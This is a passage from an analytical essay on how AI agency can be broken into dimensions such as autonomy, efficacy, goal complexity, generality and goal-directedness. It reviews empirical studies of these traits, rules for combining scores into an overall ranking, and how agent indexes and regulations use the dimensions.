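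Other accounts nest one trait inside another. *Defining AI Agents* treats intentionality and goal complexity as components of goal-directed behaviour, and coherence as a component of intentionality. By contrast, Dung lists intentionality alongside goal-directedness, and Ngo lists coherence alongside planning. Nesting is a legitimate way to organise traits, but a trait and its component are not separate dimensions. If a system becomes more coherent, its scores for intentionality and goal-directed behaviour should also rise.

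### One name for different traits

Sometimes two accounts use the same word but disagree about the same system. Dung denies that an unaided language model has any autonomy or efficacy, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 out of 5 for each. The previous section explained the difference over autonomy, which concerns the model's need for a prompt.

The efficacy scores differ because Dung gives the model no credit for what people do after reading its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it some credit, because its answers can influence how people think and decide. All three could agree on every fact about the chatbot and still score it differently.

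Converting one scale into the other would not help, because the two rank systems differently. Dung ranks game-playing AI above a language model on efficacy, since a game program at least controls something in a virtual world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, since effects on a simulated board matter less to people than effects on a reader's decisions. Dung measures control without human help, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure expected influence on things people care about. Both are worth knowing, and a profile could include both under different names.

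A study that borrows a scale can also take on an overlap between its dimensions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on how people judge who or what caused a harm. The researchers adopt Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent and vary only autonomy between their scenarios, holding efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. People can follow such scenarios, which suggests that the traits differ in meaning. But the researchers understand autonomy partly as a system's generation of its own goals, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count as the highest level of goal complexity. A scenario in which the AI chooses its own goal therefore changes both autonomy and goal complexity.

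### Flexible plans and rigid preferences

Two lists can even appear to contradict each other. In *AGI safety from first principles*, flexibility makes a system more agentic, while in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph say preference rigidity does.

Ngo's flexibility and Boddy and Joseph's rigidity mostly do not conflict, because they apply to different things. Ngo means that a system can change its plans when circumstances change, while Boddy and Joseph mean mainly that it keeps the same preferences from one task to the next. A traveller who takes a train to Rome after the airline cancels the flight has changed the route but kept the destination. Boddy and Joseph also include Ngo's trait in another dimension, goal persistence, which they define as continuing to pursue a goal by adapting strategies when the first attempts fail.

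Some conflict remains, since Boddy and Joseph's definition of rigidity covers "decision patterns" as well as preferences. One of their examples is a system that favours certain approaches whatever the task requires. A coding agent that always rewrites programs in its preferred language would therefore score high on rigidity, and Ngo would call it inflexible. Limiting rigidity to preferences about outcomes would remove most of the overlap, although a system might also value a method for its own sake, which would make the method part of its goal.

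The list from the Causal Incentives Working Group, described in the first section, conflicts more directly with the list that includes preference rigidity. It treats adaptation as the most important feature of agency, and how readily a system takes on new goals as an aspect of adaptation. The distinction between plans and goals doesn't resolve this conflict, because both lists are about goals. An assistant that adopts whatever goal each user gives it is highly adaptable on the Working Group's list and has low preference rigidity on the other. The lists differ on whether an agent must have lasting goals of its own.

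### Ability and effort

Whether the traits vary independently in practice is an empirical question. It is hard to test partly because a system may fail at a task either because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and criticise earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues', for largely equating it with good performance.

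Their score compares a model's actual result with the result it would get if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Choosing at random would give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities should allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

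Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to estimate what a model could achieve. In the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so averaging four measurements halves the typical error. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated which blocks a model with those mistakes would choose, and compared that with what it actually built. Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong. They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 30 times in each setting, with three, four or five blocks.

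No model was fully goal-directed on every task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Strong performance and high goal-directedness also did not always occur together. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. On the same task, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness without solving it perfectly.

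This is good evidence that ability and goal-directedness can vary separately. It supports Bengio and colleagues in treating intelligence and goal-directedness as different pillars, and Shavit and colleagues in distinguishing agenticness from performance. The models are old, but results from them can still show that the two need not go together. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

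The experiment provides less evidence about whether goal-directedness is separate from planning. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that a model knows how to combine the steps of the larger task, because otherwise bad planning would look like lack of effort. They checked the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A low score could also reflect a competing goal. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and measuring each block ten times requires a long answer.

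Everitt and colleagues also tried to change goal-directedness by changing the instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well short of what its abilities allowed. The instructions didn't change the model's weights, and if they also left its ability unchanged, they adjusted goal-directedness alone. But a model told that its answer doesn't matter might also estimate single blocks less carefully, which would lower its scores on the separate tests of ability.

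In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) approached the same difficulty by comparing similar tasks. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and had more walls, but that alone could reflect either less ability or less goal-directedness. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless and the task easier, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Inability is a poor explanation for these detours, since the model had always succeeded at the harder version.

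Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This gives researchers another way to separate the two traits. A model that heads for the wrong square because its map is wrong has a problem with ability, while one that has the right map but doesn't head for the goal has a problem with goal-directedness.

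### Coherence and longer tasks

Whether coherence comes with ability matters for safety, because an AI would need both to carry out a long plan that nobody wanted. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence by giving models the same task many times and dividing their error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

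For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A model that always answers 2 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 1 half the time and −1 the other half is right on average. Its squared error is 1, all of it variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. The second model is better but less coherent, so the measure doesn't simply track ability.

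Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. That could be because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than usual were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

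More capable models aren't reliably more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones, and on easy questions their errors were also more coherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

In the study, averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, without changing bias. Averaging four answers should therefore leave about a quarter of the variance. This works for multiple-choice questions, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

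The results on reasoning length show why adjustability should not be inferred from correlations. Attempts that happened to run long were more incoherent, but giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so having a model think less would not necessarily make it more coherent. A long attempt may be long because something has already gone wrong, whereas a larger budget may give the model time to correct itself.

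Ngo's coherence, a system's unity behind the plan it judges best, also differs slightly from what error-incoherence measures. A model that followed one plan faithfully in each attempt but chose a different plan every time would be incoherent for Hägele and colleagues but not for Ngo. *Defining AI Agents* uses coherence in a third sense, to mean that a system's reasoning is rational and internally consistent. The experiment shows that ability and consistency between attempts do not always go together, but it leaves open whether the same is true of ability and the other two kinds of coherence.

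### How many traits there are

Researchers can record many kinds of behaviour and look for groups that vary together, instead of starting with a list of dimensions. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few underlying factors. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied it to 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models. A language model labelled each step by what the agent was doing, such as planning or analysing. The researchers then kept the features that were stable for a given model, consistent across tasks and different between models.

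Two factors together explained 78 per cent of the variation in the 31 features that described actions. A "planful" model writes what it will do next at almost every step. A "deliberate" model analyses the latest observation before acting. More planful models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38), while deliberateness had almost no relation to success (0.06). Newer models tended to be more planful and less deliberate.

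The two factors relate differently to success and release date, which is the best evidence that they are distinct. Their lack of correlation is not evidence, because Zhao and colleagues used a version of the method that forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Being planful is also different from planning in Dung's sense. GPT-5.1 is the least planful of the 80 models, and the researchers describe it as planning once at the start and then running long batches of commands. Someone measuring how far ahead a system plans might give it a high score for that.

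Finding two factors also doesn't show that a list of four or five dimensions is too long. Zhao and colleagues wanted to describe the models themselves, so they statistically removed the effects of the task and of the harness, the software around the model. Governance lists cover much of what they removed, including how far a system can act without approval.

### Autonomy in use

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of actions taken through customers' software, Claude rated the actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Agents can evidently act with more autonomy on tasks that carry less risk.

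Risk is only a rough proxy for efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link the two, but showing a user a patient's medical records scored 4.4 for risk even though it does not change the records. Some of the riskiest actions may also have been tests. The scores depend on Claude's judgement, which Anthropic considers better suited to comparing actions than to measuring any one of them.

Autonomy and goal complexity tend to rise together in use. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who give Claude more freedom, may also bring it harder tasks. Both explanations are consistent with the two traits being separate, but they suggest that requiring approval for every action could reduce goal complexity as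 well as autonomy, by leading users to give the agent simpler tasks.

Greater complexity can also reduce autonomy. In Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent may thus work with less human involvement on harder tasks but also ask for help more often, which a single autonomy score would hide.

Autonomy may itself be more than one dimension. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a classifier to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Claude therefore had much more autonomy over means than over ends. Other lists treat these as separate traits. Chan and colleagues' underspecification is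 about leaving the method to the system, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generating goals as part of goal complexity.

### Adjusting one trait inside a model

Changing an AI's permissions adjusts its autonomy from outside. Boddy and Joseph want to adjust its traits from inside, with separate "sliders" for preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. An AI that runs critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence. Their proposal, which they have not yet tested, depends on being able to adjust each trait without changing the others.

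Each slider would add a pattern, represented as a direction, to the model's internal activity, and a probe would measure each trait along its own direction. If the independence slider adds α times *v* and the persistence probe reads along *w*, the persistence reading changes by α × (*w* · *v*), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. If both directions have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, moving the independence slider by 2 units moves the persistence reading by 1. Even perpendicular directions would not guarantee separate behaviour, because later layers can mix them.

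Researchers may also have little room to adjust each dimension. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes attempts to steer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, along similar directions for nine agentic traits, including being autonomous, adaptable and goal-oriented. The traits proved hard to shift, which the researchers had expected because developers already train models to have them. When a trait barely changes, researchers have little opportunity to find out whether the others change with it.

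## Combining the dimensions into one degree of agency

People often call one AI product more agentic than another, or say that AI in general is becoming more agentic, without saying in what respect. If agency has several dimensions, such claims need an aggregation rule, which turns scores on those dimensions into one overall ranking or number.

According to Dung, someone who says that system A has higher agency than system B should name the dimension if they have only one in mind. He holds that the claim, taken literally, is true if A dominates B, meaning that A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. He doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, since each may be ahead in some respects.

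### What dominance can rank

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rank the four systems they profile, but the profiles are a convenient test of rules for combining the dimensions. The rankings worked out here only illustrate how different rules behave. In the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, the Waymo car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2, 2, 3 and 3, and AlphaGo scores 3, 1, 2 and 1.

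Claude dominates ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the car dominates AlphaGo. The other three pairs are unranked because the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude or ChatGPT but less generality, and ChatGPT is ahead of AlphaGo on every dimension except autonomy.

Unranked systems are not tied. If Claude and the car were tied, any improvement to Claude would put it ahead. But a new version of Claude that scored 5 for goal complexity instead of 4 would dominate the old version and still be behind the car on autonomy and efficacy, so the new version and the car would remain unranked.

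An advantage of dominance is that nobody needs to decide how much each dimension matters. But it is sensitive to individual scores. If a rater gave the car a 3 for generality, the car would dominate both Claude and ChatGPT, and dominance would rank five of the six pairs instead of three.

Long lists of dimensions also make dominance rarer. If scores varied independently and never tied, the probability that one of two systems dominates the other would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for *n* dimensions, or one in 8 for four dimensions and one in 512 for ten. Real traits often rise together, which makes dominance more common. But if each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension, adding more dimensions cannot make either one dominant.

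A more serious problem is that dominance doesn't take into account the size of a difference. On Dung's account, a person with locked-in syndrome lacks only efficacy. A simple robot that carries boxes without help scores higher on efficacy but much lower on nearly every other dimension. Neither dominates the other, yet most people would readily call the person more of an agent. To rank the person higher, a rule has to allow compensation, where a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another.

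### Letting scores compensate

Adding up the scores is the simplest rule that lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Multiplying them also allows this, but a low score then reduces the result more. Ranking systems by their lowest score doesn't allow it at all. Counting how many scores reach some level, such as 3, allows it a little, although a 5 then counts for no more than a 3.

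| Rule | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Product | 128 | 108 | 36 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Number of scores of 3 or more | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The car ranks first under the sum and the product, and Claude ranks first under the other two rules. The three rankings already settled by dominance stay the same under all four rules.

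The plain sum also gives one level of generality the same weight as one level of autonomy. If generality has weight *g* and the other dimensions have weight 1, Claude's total is 10 + 3*g* and the car's is 12 + 2*g*, so Claude has the higher total when *g* is greater than 2. Someone worried mainly about unemployment might choose such a weight, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect more general agents to be able to displace a wider range of workers.

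But the weights don't have to be exact. As long as no dimension counts for more than twice as much as any other, the car ranks at least as high as Claude, Claude at least as high as ChatGPT, and ChatGPT at least as high as AlphaGo. People who disagree moderately about weights can therefore still agree on comparisons that dominance doesn't settle.

The numbers attached to the levels are harder to defend than the weights, because any increasing series of numbers would record the same order. Someone might argue that moving from closely related tasks (level 2 of generality) to several different domains (level 3) is an unusually big step, and renumber levels 3, 4 and 5 as 5, 6 and 7. The systems and the order of the levels are unchanged, but Claude's total is now 15 and the car's is still 14.

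### Adding levels without a common unit

The same difficulty affects many other concepts. How democratic a country is, for example, depends on things like voter turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its courts. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, study how such dimensions could combine into an overall comparison. They use social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group ranking, and treat each dimension like a voter.

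The type of scale determines how a rule can use a score. The levels of autonomy are only ordinal, whereas an interval scale has meaningful differences. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as going from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as mass, also has a meaningful zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as much as 10.

Adding scores requires steps whose sizes can be compared, and multiplying them requires a meaningful zero. Level 1 of generality means that a system can master only one task, which one could reasonably call no generality. Lowering every generality score by 1 to reflect this leaves the order of the sums unchanged, because every system loses one point. But it reverses the order of the car's and Claude's products, since the car's falls from 128 to 4 × 4 × 4 × 1 = 64 and Claude's falls from 108 to 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72.

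Hedden and Nebel point out that the dimensions of a concept may have different types of scale. This could easily happen with agency. If researchers measured goal complexity by the number of steps in a plan, it would have a ratio scale, while autonomy would still have only ordered levels. One could "dumb down" the richer scale and record only which plan is longer, but the scale would then no longer show that a 1,000-step plan exceeds a 10-step plan by more than an 11-step plan does.

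The alternative is to "smart up" the poorer scale by giving it structure it lacks. The Borda score, for example, counts how many other systems do worse on a dimension. Among the four systems, the Borda totals are 9 for the Waymo car, 7 for Claude, 4 for ChatGPT and 1 for AlphaGo. If three more self-driving cars with the same profile as the Waymo car join the comparison, Claude gains three points because it is more general than each of them, and the Waymo car gains none because it only ties with them. Claude then leads by 10 to 9, although neither system has changed.

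A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that the trouble goes deeper than a few badly chosen rules. Suppose that a rule has to rank at least three things, and that their dimensions fall into two or more groups that cannot be compared with each other. The following demands all seem reasonable:

- The rule ranks every pair, without going round in circles, whatever the scores are.
- How it ranks two things depends only on their own scores, and it treats them as equal if they score the same on every dimension.
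- Whatever scores higher on every dimension ranks higher overall.
- Tiny changes in the scores cannot overturn a clear ranking.
- Renumbering a scale makes no difference if the new numbers carry the same information.
- No group of dimensions settles every comparison while the rest count for nothing.

Khmelnitskaya showed that no rule can meet all of these demands. If each dimension has its own ordinal scale, a rule that meets the other demands must let a single dimension decide everything. The theorem assumes that scores can take any value, so it doesn't strictly apply to six fixed levels, but the renumbered generality scale shows the same problem in a small case.

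### Ways out of the theorem

Each solution gives up one of the demands, and Dung's rule gives up ranking every pair. Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the more orthodox view that things are always comparable if the word "more" applies to them at all. If that view is right, the car has more agency than Claude, less, or exactly the same amount, even if no one can tell which. Dominance would then give only part of the ranking.

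One could instead rank one system above another if it scores higher on more dimensions. This works well for the four profiles and gives the same order as the sum, but it can produce a cycle. If systems A, B and C score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three dimensions, A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, each time by two dimensions to one.

Another option is lexical priority, which ranks systems by the most important dimension and uses the next one only to break ties. If autonomy comes first and efficacy second, the order from most to least agentic is the car, Claude, AlphaGo, ChatGPT. If generality comes first and autonomy second, it is Claude, ChatGPT, the car, AlphaGo. When autonomy comes first, even the smallest lead in it outweighs any deficit in the other dimensions. Hedden and Nebel find this kind of priority too extreme for many concepts.

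They prefer to question the demand that renumbering leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose two people measure the length, width and height of some boxes, and one writes down numbers twice as large as the other's. Either they disagree about the size of the boxes, or the one with the larger numbers is using half-inches and the other inches. The usual mathematical framework cannot distinguish these cases because it records numbers without their units. A ranking should not change because someone switched to half-inches, but it may well change if the boxes are really bigger.

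Renumbering level 3 of generality as level 5 can mean two different things. If it is only a new label, anyone who adds up scores should first convert the labels back, as they would convert pounds to kilograms, and the totals stay the same. If it is a claim that level 3 is much further above level 2 than people had assumed, the ranking changes for a good reason.

Hedden and Nebel's argument shows that an overall degree of agency isn't incoherent just because its dimensions have different scales. But someone still has to argue for a rule for weighing the dimensions against each other, for instance that one step of generality counts as much as two steps of autonomy. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular rule, and they allow that for some concepts there may be no fact about which rule is correct. Agency could be one of these concepts, because the dimensional accounts give little reason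 to prefer one rule to another.

### Traits that work together

A weighted sum assumes that each characteristic adds the same amount to agency, whatever the levels of the others. Chan and colleagues write that their four characteristics increase agency "particularly in combination", which suggests an interaction, in which the effect of one characteristic depends on the level of another.

Two chatbots that can only produce text might both score 1 for directness of impact, while one scores 4 for planning and the other scores 1. If a company lets both act directly on its computer systems, their directness scores might rise to 4. Adding the two scores gives each chatbot an increase of 3, whereas multiplying them raises the good planner from 4 to 16 and the bad planner only from 1 to 4. Multiplying better reflects what worries people about agents, since direct access lets a good planner carry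 out long plans that nobody checks, while a bad planner has few to carry out.

Chan and colleagues' view that factory robots can be autonomous without having agency also fits better if the characteristics interact than if they are simply added together. Under addition, the robots' directness of impact would give them some agency by itself. If the characteristics multiply, or if one counts only when another is present, it might give them none. But Chan and colleagues don't state a rule, and "particularly in combination" could also mean only that a system with all four characteristics has the most agency.

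The one clear interaction in Dung's account is that a system without goals scores zero on every other dimension. He describes no further interaction once a system has minimal goals. Bengio and colleagues go further, holding that removing any one of their three pillars eliminates agency, as if the pillars were multiplied together.

However, multiplying the scores penalizes every weakness, including some that hardly seem to matter. The Waymo car's low generality halves its product compared with a car that scored 4, but it is doubtful that being unable to write poetry makes the car half as much of an agent. The interaction between planning and directness is plausible because there is an explanation for it, but every other pair of traits would need its own explanation.

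Intuition is unlikely to settle how to combine the dimensions. According to *Discrete dimension accessibility in multidimensional concepts*, earlier studies found that people add up the defining dimensions of artefacts when they classify them, but combine those of biological kinds non-additively. An AI agent is an artefact, but many of the traits used to define its agency come from descriptions of people and animals, so people might combine them either way.

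### Schemes with totals and weights

None of the founding accounts (Ngo's list, the two governance lists from 2023, and the accounts by Dung and by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) appears to give numerical weights for combining its dimensions. Some more recent schemes calculate a total, but several of them measure something other than agency.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) averages scores from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory across sessions, social agency and goal formation. Each system gets one average for when someone is using it and another for when it is idle. Claude Code gets 2.29 in use and 0.57 when idle, and ChatGPT gets 1.57 and 0.86. The averages give every dimension equal weight, but Presgraves acknowledges that nobody has shown that the dimensions matter equally or that the gaps between levels are equal. He considers the profile of separate scores more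 meaningful than the averages.

He also refuses to combine the two averages into one, with good reason. Claude Code scores higher in use and ChatGPT scores higher when idle, so the result would depend on how much weight the idle periods get. ChatGPT would score higher overall if they got more than five sevenths of the weight. If each average were weighted by time, which is one natural choice, Claude Code would be less agentic than ChatGPT for anyone who used each of them for less than about seven hours a day.

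In practice, averages are almost unnecessary for ranking Presgraves's six systems. In 12 of the 15 possible pairs, one system dominates the other, scoring at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. Another pair has identical scores. The only two unranked pairs compare Claude Code, which scores low for memory, with ChatGPT and with Apple's assistant Siri. Either the traits he chose tend to rise together, or a single rater tends to score a system high or low on all of them.

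Airi, a companion program meant to think and start conversations when nobody is using it, dominates the other five systems, so no choice of weights could remove it from first place. But the ranking could still reflect biased scores, since Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater. Airi's idle scores also depend on his view that a program woken by a timer can still be acting on its own initiative. He says that a rater who disagreed would cap the affected scores at 2. If that applied to all seven idle scores, their average would fall from 3.86 to 2.00, only just above the next system's 1.86.

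Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten scores between 0 and 1 in a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. This mean is calculated by raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Two equally weighted scores of 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same ordinary average, but their geometric mean is only √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

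A geometric mean is also sensitive to where zero is set on each scale. By default, Chojecki sets 0 at the level of a strong existing system, such as a well-tuned language model, and 1 at a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. In a plain geometric mean, an agent that excelled on nine scales but did no better than the existing system on the tenth would get a total of zero. Embodiment is one of the ten scales, so anyone scoring a purely software agent would have to leave it out or set a minimum above zero.

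*AgentAudit* (2026) uses an explicit weighted sum, but to measure how far people can trust an agent rather than how agentic it is. It combines ten scores, covering areas such as planning, memory and security, into a total between 0 and 100. The weights are unequal because failures at different stages carry different risks, but they are default values not yet calibrated against evidence.

*AgentAudit* also limits how far high scores can compensate for low ones. If an agent scores 29.9 or lower on security, faithful tool use or execution integrity, its total cannot exceed 30. Suppose, for simplicity, that all weights are equal and an agent scores 90 on everything except security. Its total is 84 if it scores 30 on security, but drops to 30 if it scores 29.9. The demand about tiny changes is meant to prevent such jumps, but this one may be worth accepting if a serious security flaw makes an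 agent unusable however well it plans.

Even the length of a scale can act as a weight. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to score the risk from agents, grades potential harm from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. In a simple sum, moving from the lowest to the highest grade would add 9 points for harm but only 4 for autonomy.

Other schemes weight dimensions informally. In its business guide *The six dimensions of AI agents* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm EY asks companies to rate their systems as low, medium or high on six capabilities. Goal complexity and independent execution are primary, while generality, adaptability, environmental complexity and impact are secondary. According to EY's *Unlocking the potential of agentic AI*, the primary capabilities determine whether a system is agentic at all, and the secondary ones only help determine how agentic it is.

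EY's *Six steps to enhance governance and increase agentic AI's value* gives no formula for turning its six ratings into a level of agency. In one of its examples, an assistant that reviews contracts has low to medium independent execution, low goal complexity and low impact. In another, a system that matches invoices to orders and approves payments has high independent execution, high goal complexity and medium impact. The payment system rates higher on all three, so it would count as more agentic however the ratings were weighted.

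It is harder to compare a program that runs part of a chemical plant, which has simple goals but a very large impact, with a research assistant that pursues complex goals but affects only its reader. Treating impact as secondary suggests that the research assistant is more agentic, but doesn't specify how large a difference in impact would reverse that ranking. Making impact secondary also seems odd for a company that wants to manage risk, because the plant program could do far more damage.

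### When a decision needs a total

A defender of profiles can reply that the dimensions don't need to be combined into one score, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each one to answer a different question about safeguards. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy helps determine how much safety testing is appropriate. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check an agent's work, since comparing a summary with one written by a person is much easier than evaluating a long plan. Generality helps determine whether rules for a single industry are enough.

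Adding the scores together can also hide a weakness in one dimension. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and risk management, warns that an agent that completes tasks and coordinates well can get a high combined score even if it explains its decisions poorly. The review recommends publishing the separate scores alongside any total. *AgentAudit* keeps the separate scores and calculates a total only because comparing ten scores across many agents is difficult. That difficulty is a good reason to provide a total as a summary, but not to base a decision on it.

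Some decisions do require a single ranking. An inspector who has time to examine only one system has to choose between the Waymo car and Claude, and dominance won't settle the choice. The inspector can still choose without deciding which is more of an agent, because the purpose of the inspection determines how to weigh the dimensions, even though the concept of agency does not. If the main concern is physical injury, efficacy should count most, and the inspector should examine the car. If the main concern is errors that spread across many industries, generality should count most, and Claude may be the better choice.

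Lawmakers could set a legal limit on agency, like the one Chan and colleagues suggested, by limiting autonomy and efficacy separately, without deciding how much agency a system has overall. A limit set at a total of 13 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales would cover both the car and Claude, but Claude's developer could get below it by restricting Claude to a narrower range of tasks. That would lower Claude's generality from 3 to 2 but leave its autonomy and efficacy the same, so separate limits on those two dimensions would prevent the developer from avoiding regulation this way.

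## How indexes and rules use the dimensions

People who compile indexes of AI agents must decide which products to list, and regulators must decide which products a duty covers. Both are yes-or-no decisions, but the dimensions describe agency by degree. Safeguards can also vary by degree, with stricter monitoring or testing for products that score higher.

### Which agents enter an index

For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of deployed agentic systems. They looked for systems that showed a combination of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics "to some significant degree", and declined to define "agent".

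The researchers compared candidates with ChatGPT-4o, which could search the web and hold open-ended conversations. A system qualified only if it had meaningfully more agency than that, judged on the four characteristics. This excluded IBM's watsonx and the customer service product Talkdesk, among others. Candidates also had to be deployed products or open source, and able to handle diverse tasks. Finally, the researchers could admit other systems at their discretion, but they did so only for systems that leading companies had announced and not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. They included 67 systems as of the end of 2024.

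Comparing candidates with a familiar product avoids a numbered scale but still requires an overall ranking. If a candidate planned better than ChatGPT-4o but affected the world less directly, neither would dominate the other, and Casper and colleagues give no rule for weighing one difference against the other. The reference product also changes. ChatGPT later gained agentic features, and the second edition lists it as an agent.

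*The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses four properties, each with a minimum, instead of the comparison. In the table, a tool call is a model's request to use another program, such as a search engine.

| Property | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does most tasks alone but may need the user for critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | Reliably makes at least three tool calls by itself, working from a high-level description of the task |
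| Environmental interaction | Can change things on a computer and choose which tools to use |
| Generality | Handles underspecified instructions and adapts to new, related tasks |

A system must meet all four minimums, so a high score on one property can't make up for falling short on another. It must also have real-world significance, shown for example by 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It must be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and capable of general-purpose work. The researchers found 95 candidates and kept 30.

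The second edition covers 30 systems, down from 67, because it was designed to describe fewer products in more depth, with 45 pieces of information about each instead of 33. It also excludes tools that can only write code, whereas about three quarters of the systems in the first edition specialised in software engineering or computer use. Claude Code is included because it can do general-purpose work by writing code.

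The new minimums are easier to check, but very different agents can meet them. An agent that makes three tool calls and one that works for days both meet the minimum for goal complexity. The autonomy requirement also combines two scales that don't quite match. The researchers map level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where a system does most tasks alone, to level 2 on another scale, where the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together. An agent that did a third of the shared work could meet the second description but not the first.

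The general-purpose requirement would exclude a Waymo car, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the car above Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both autonomy and efficacy. This exclusion is reasonable for an index of general-purpose products but would be strange in a law meant to prevent injuries.

Once a product is in the index, the index assigns a level only to its autonomy, from L1 to L5, and usually gives a range. Claude Code spans L1 to L4, depending on whether the user has turned on automatic approval. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, operates at L1 to L3 while a customer designs an agent, and at L5 once an event such as a database change triggers the agent.

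A second person reviewed every entry and found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350. But many entries record plain facts such as a product's price, so this doesn't show that two people would independently assign the same autonomy level.

### A safeguard for each dimension

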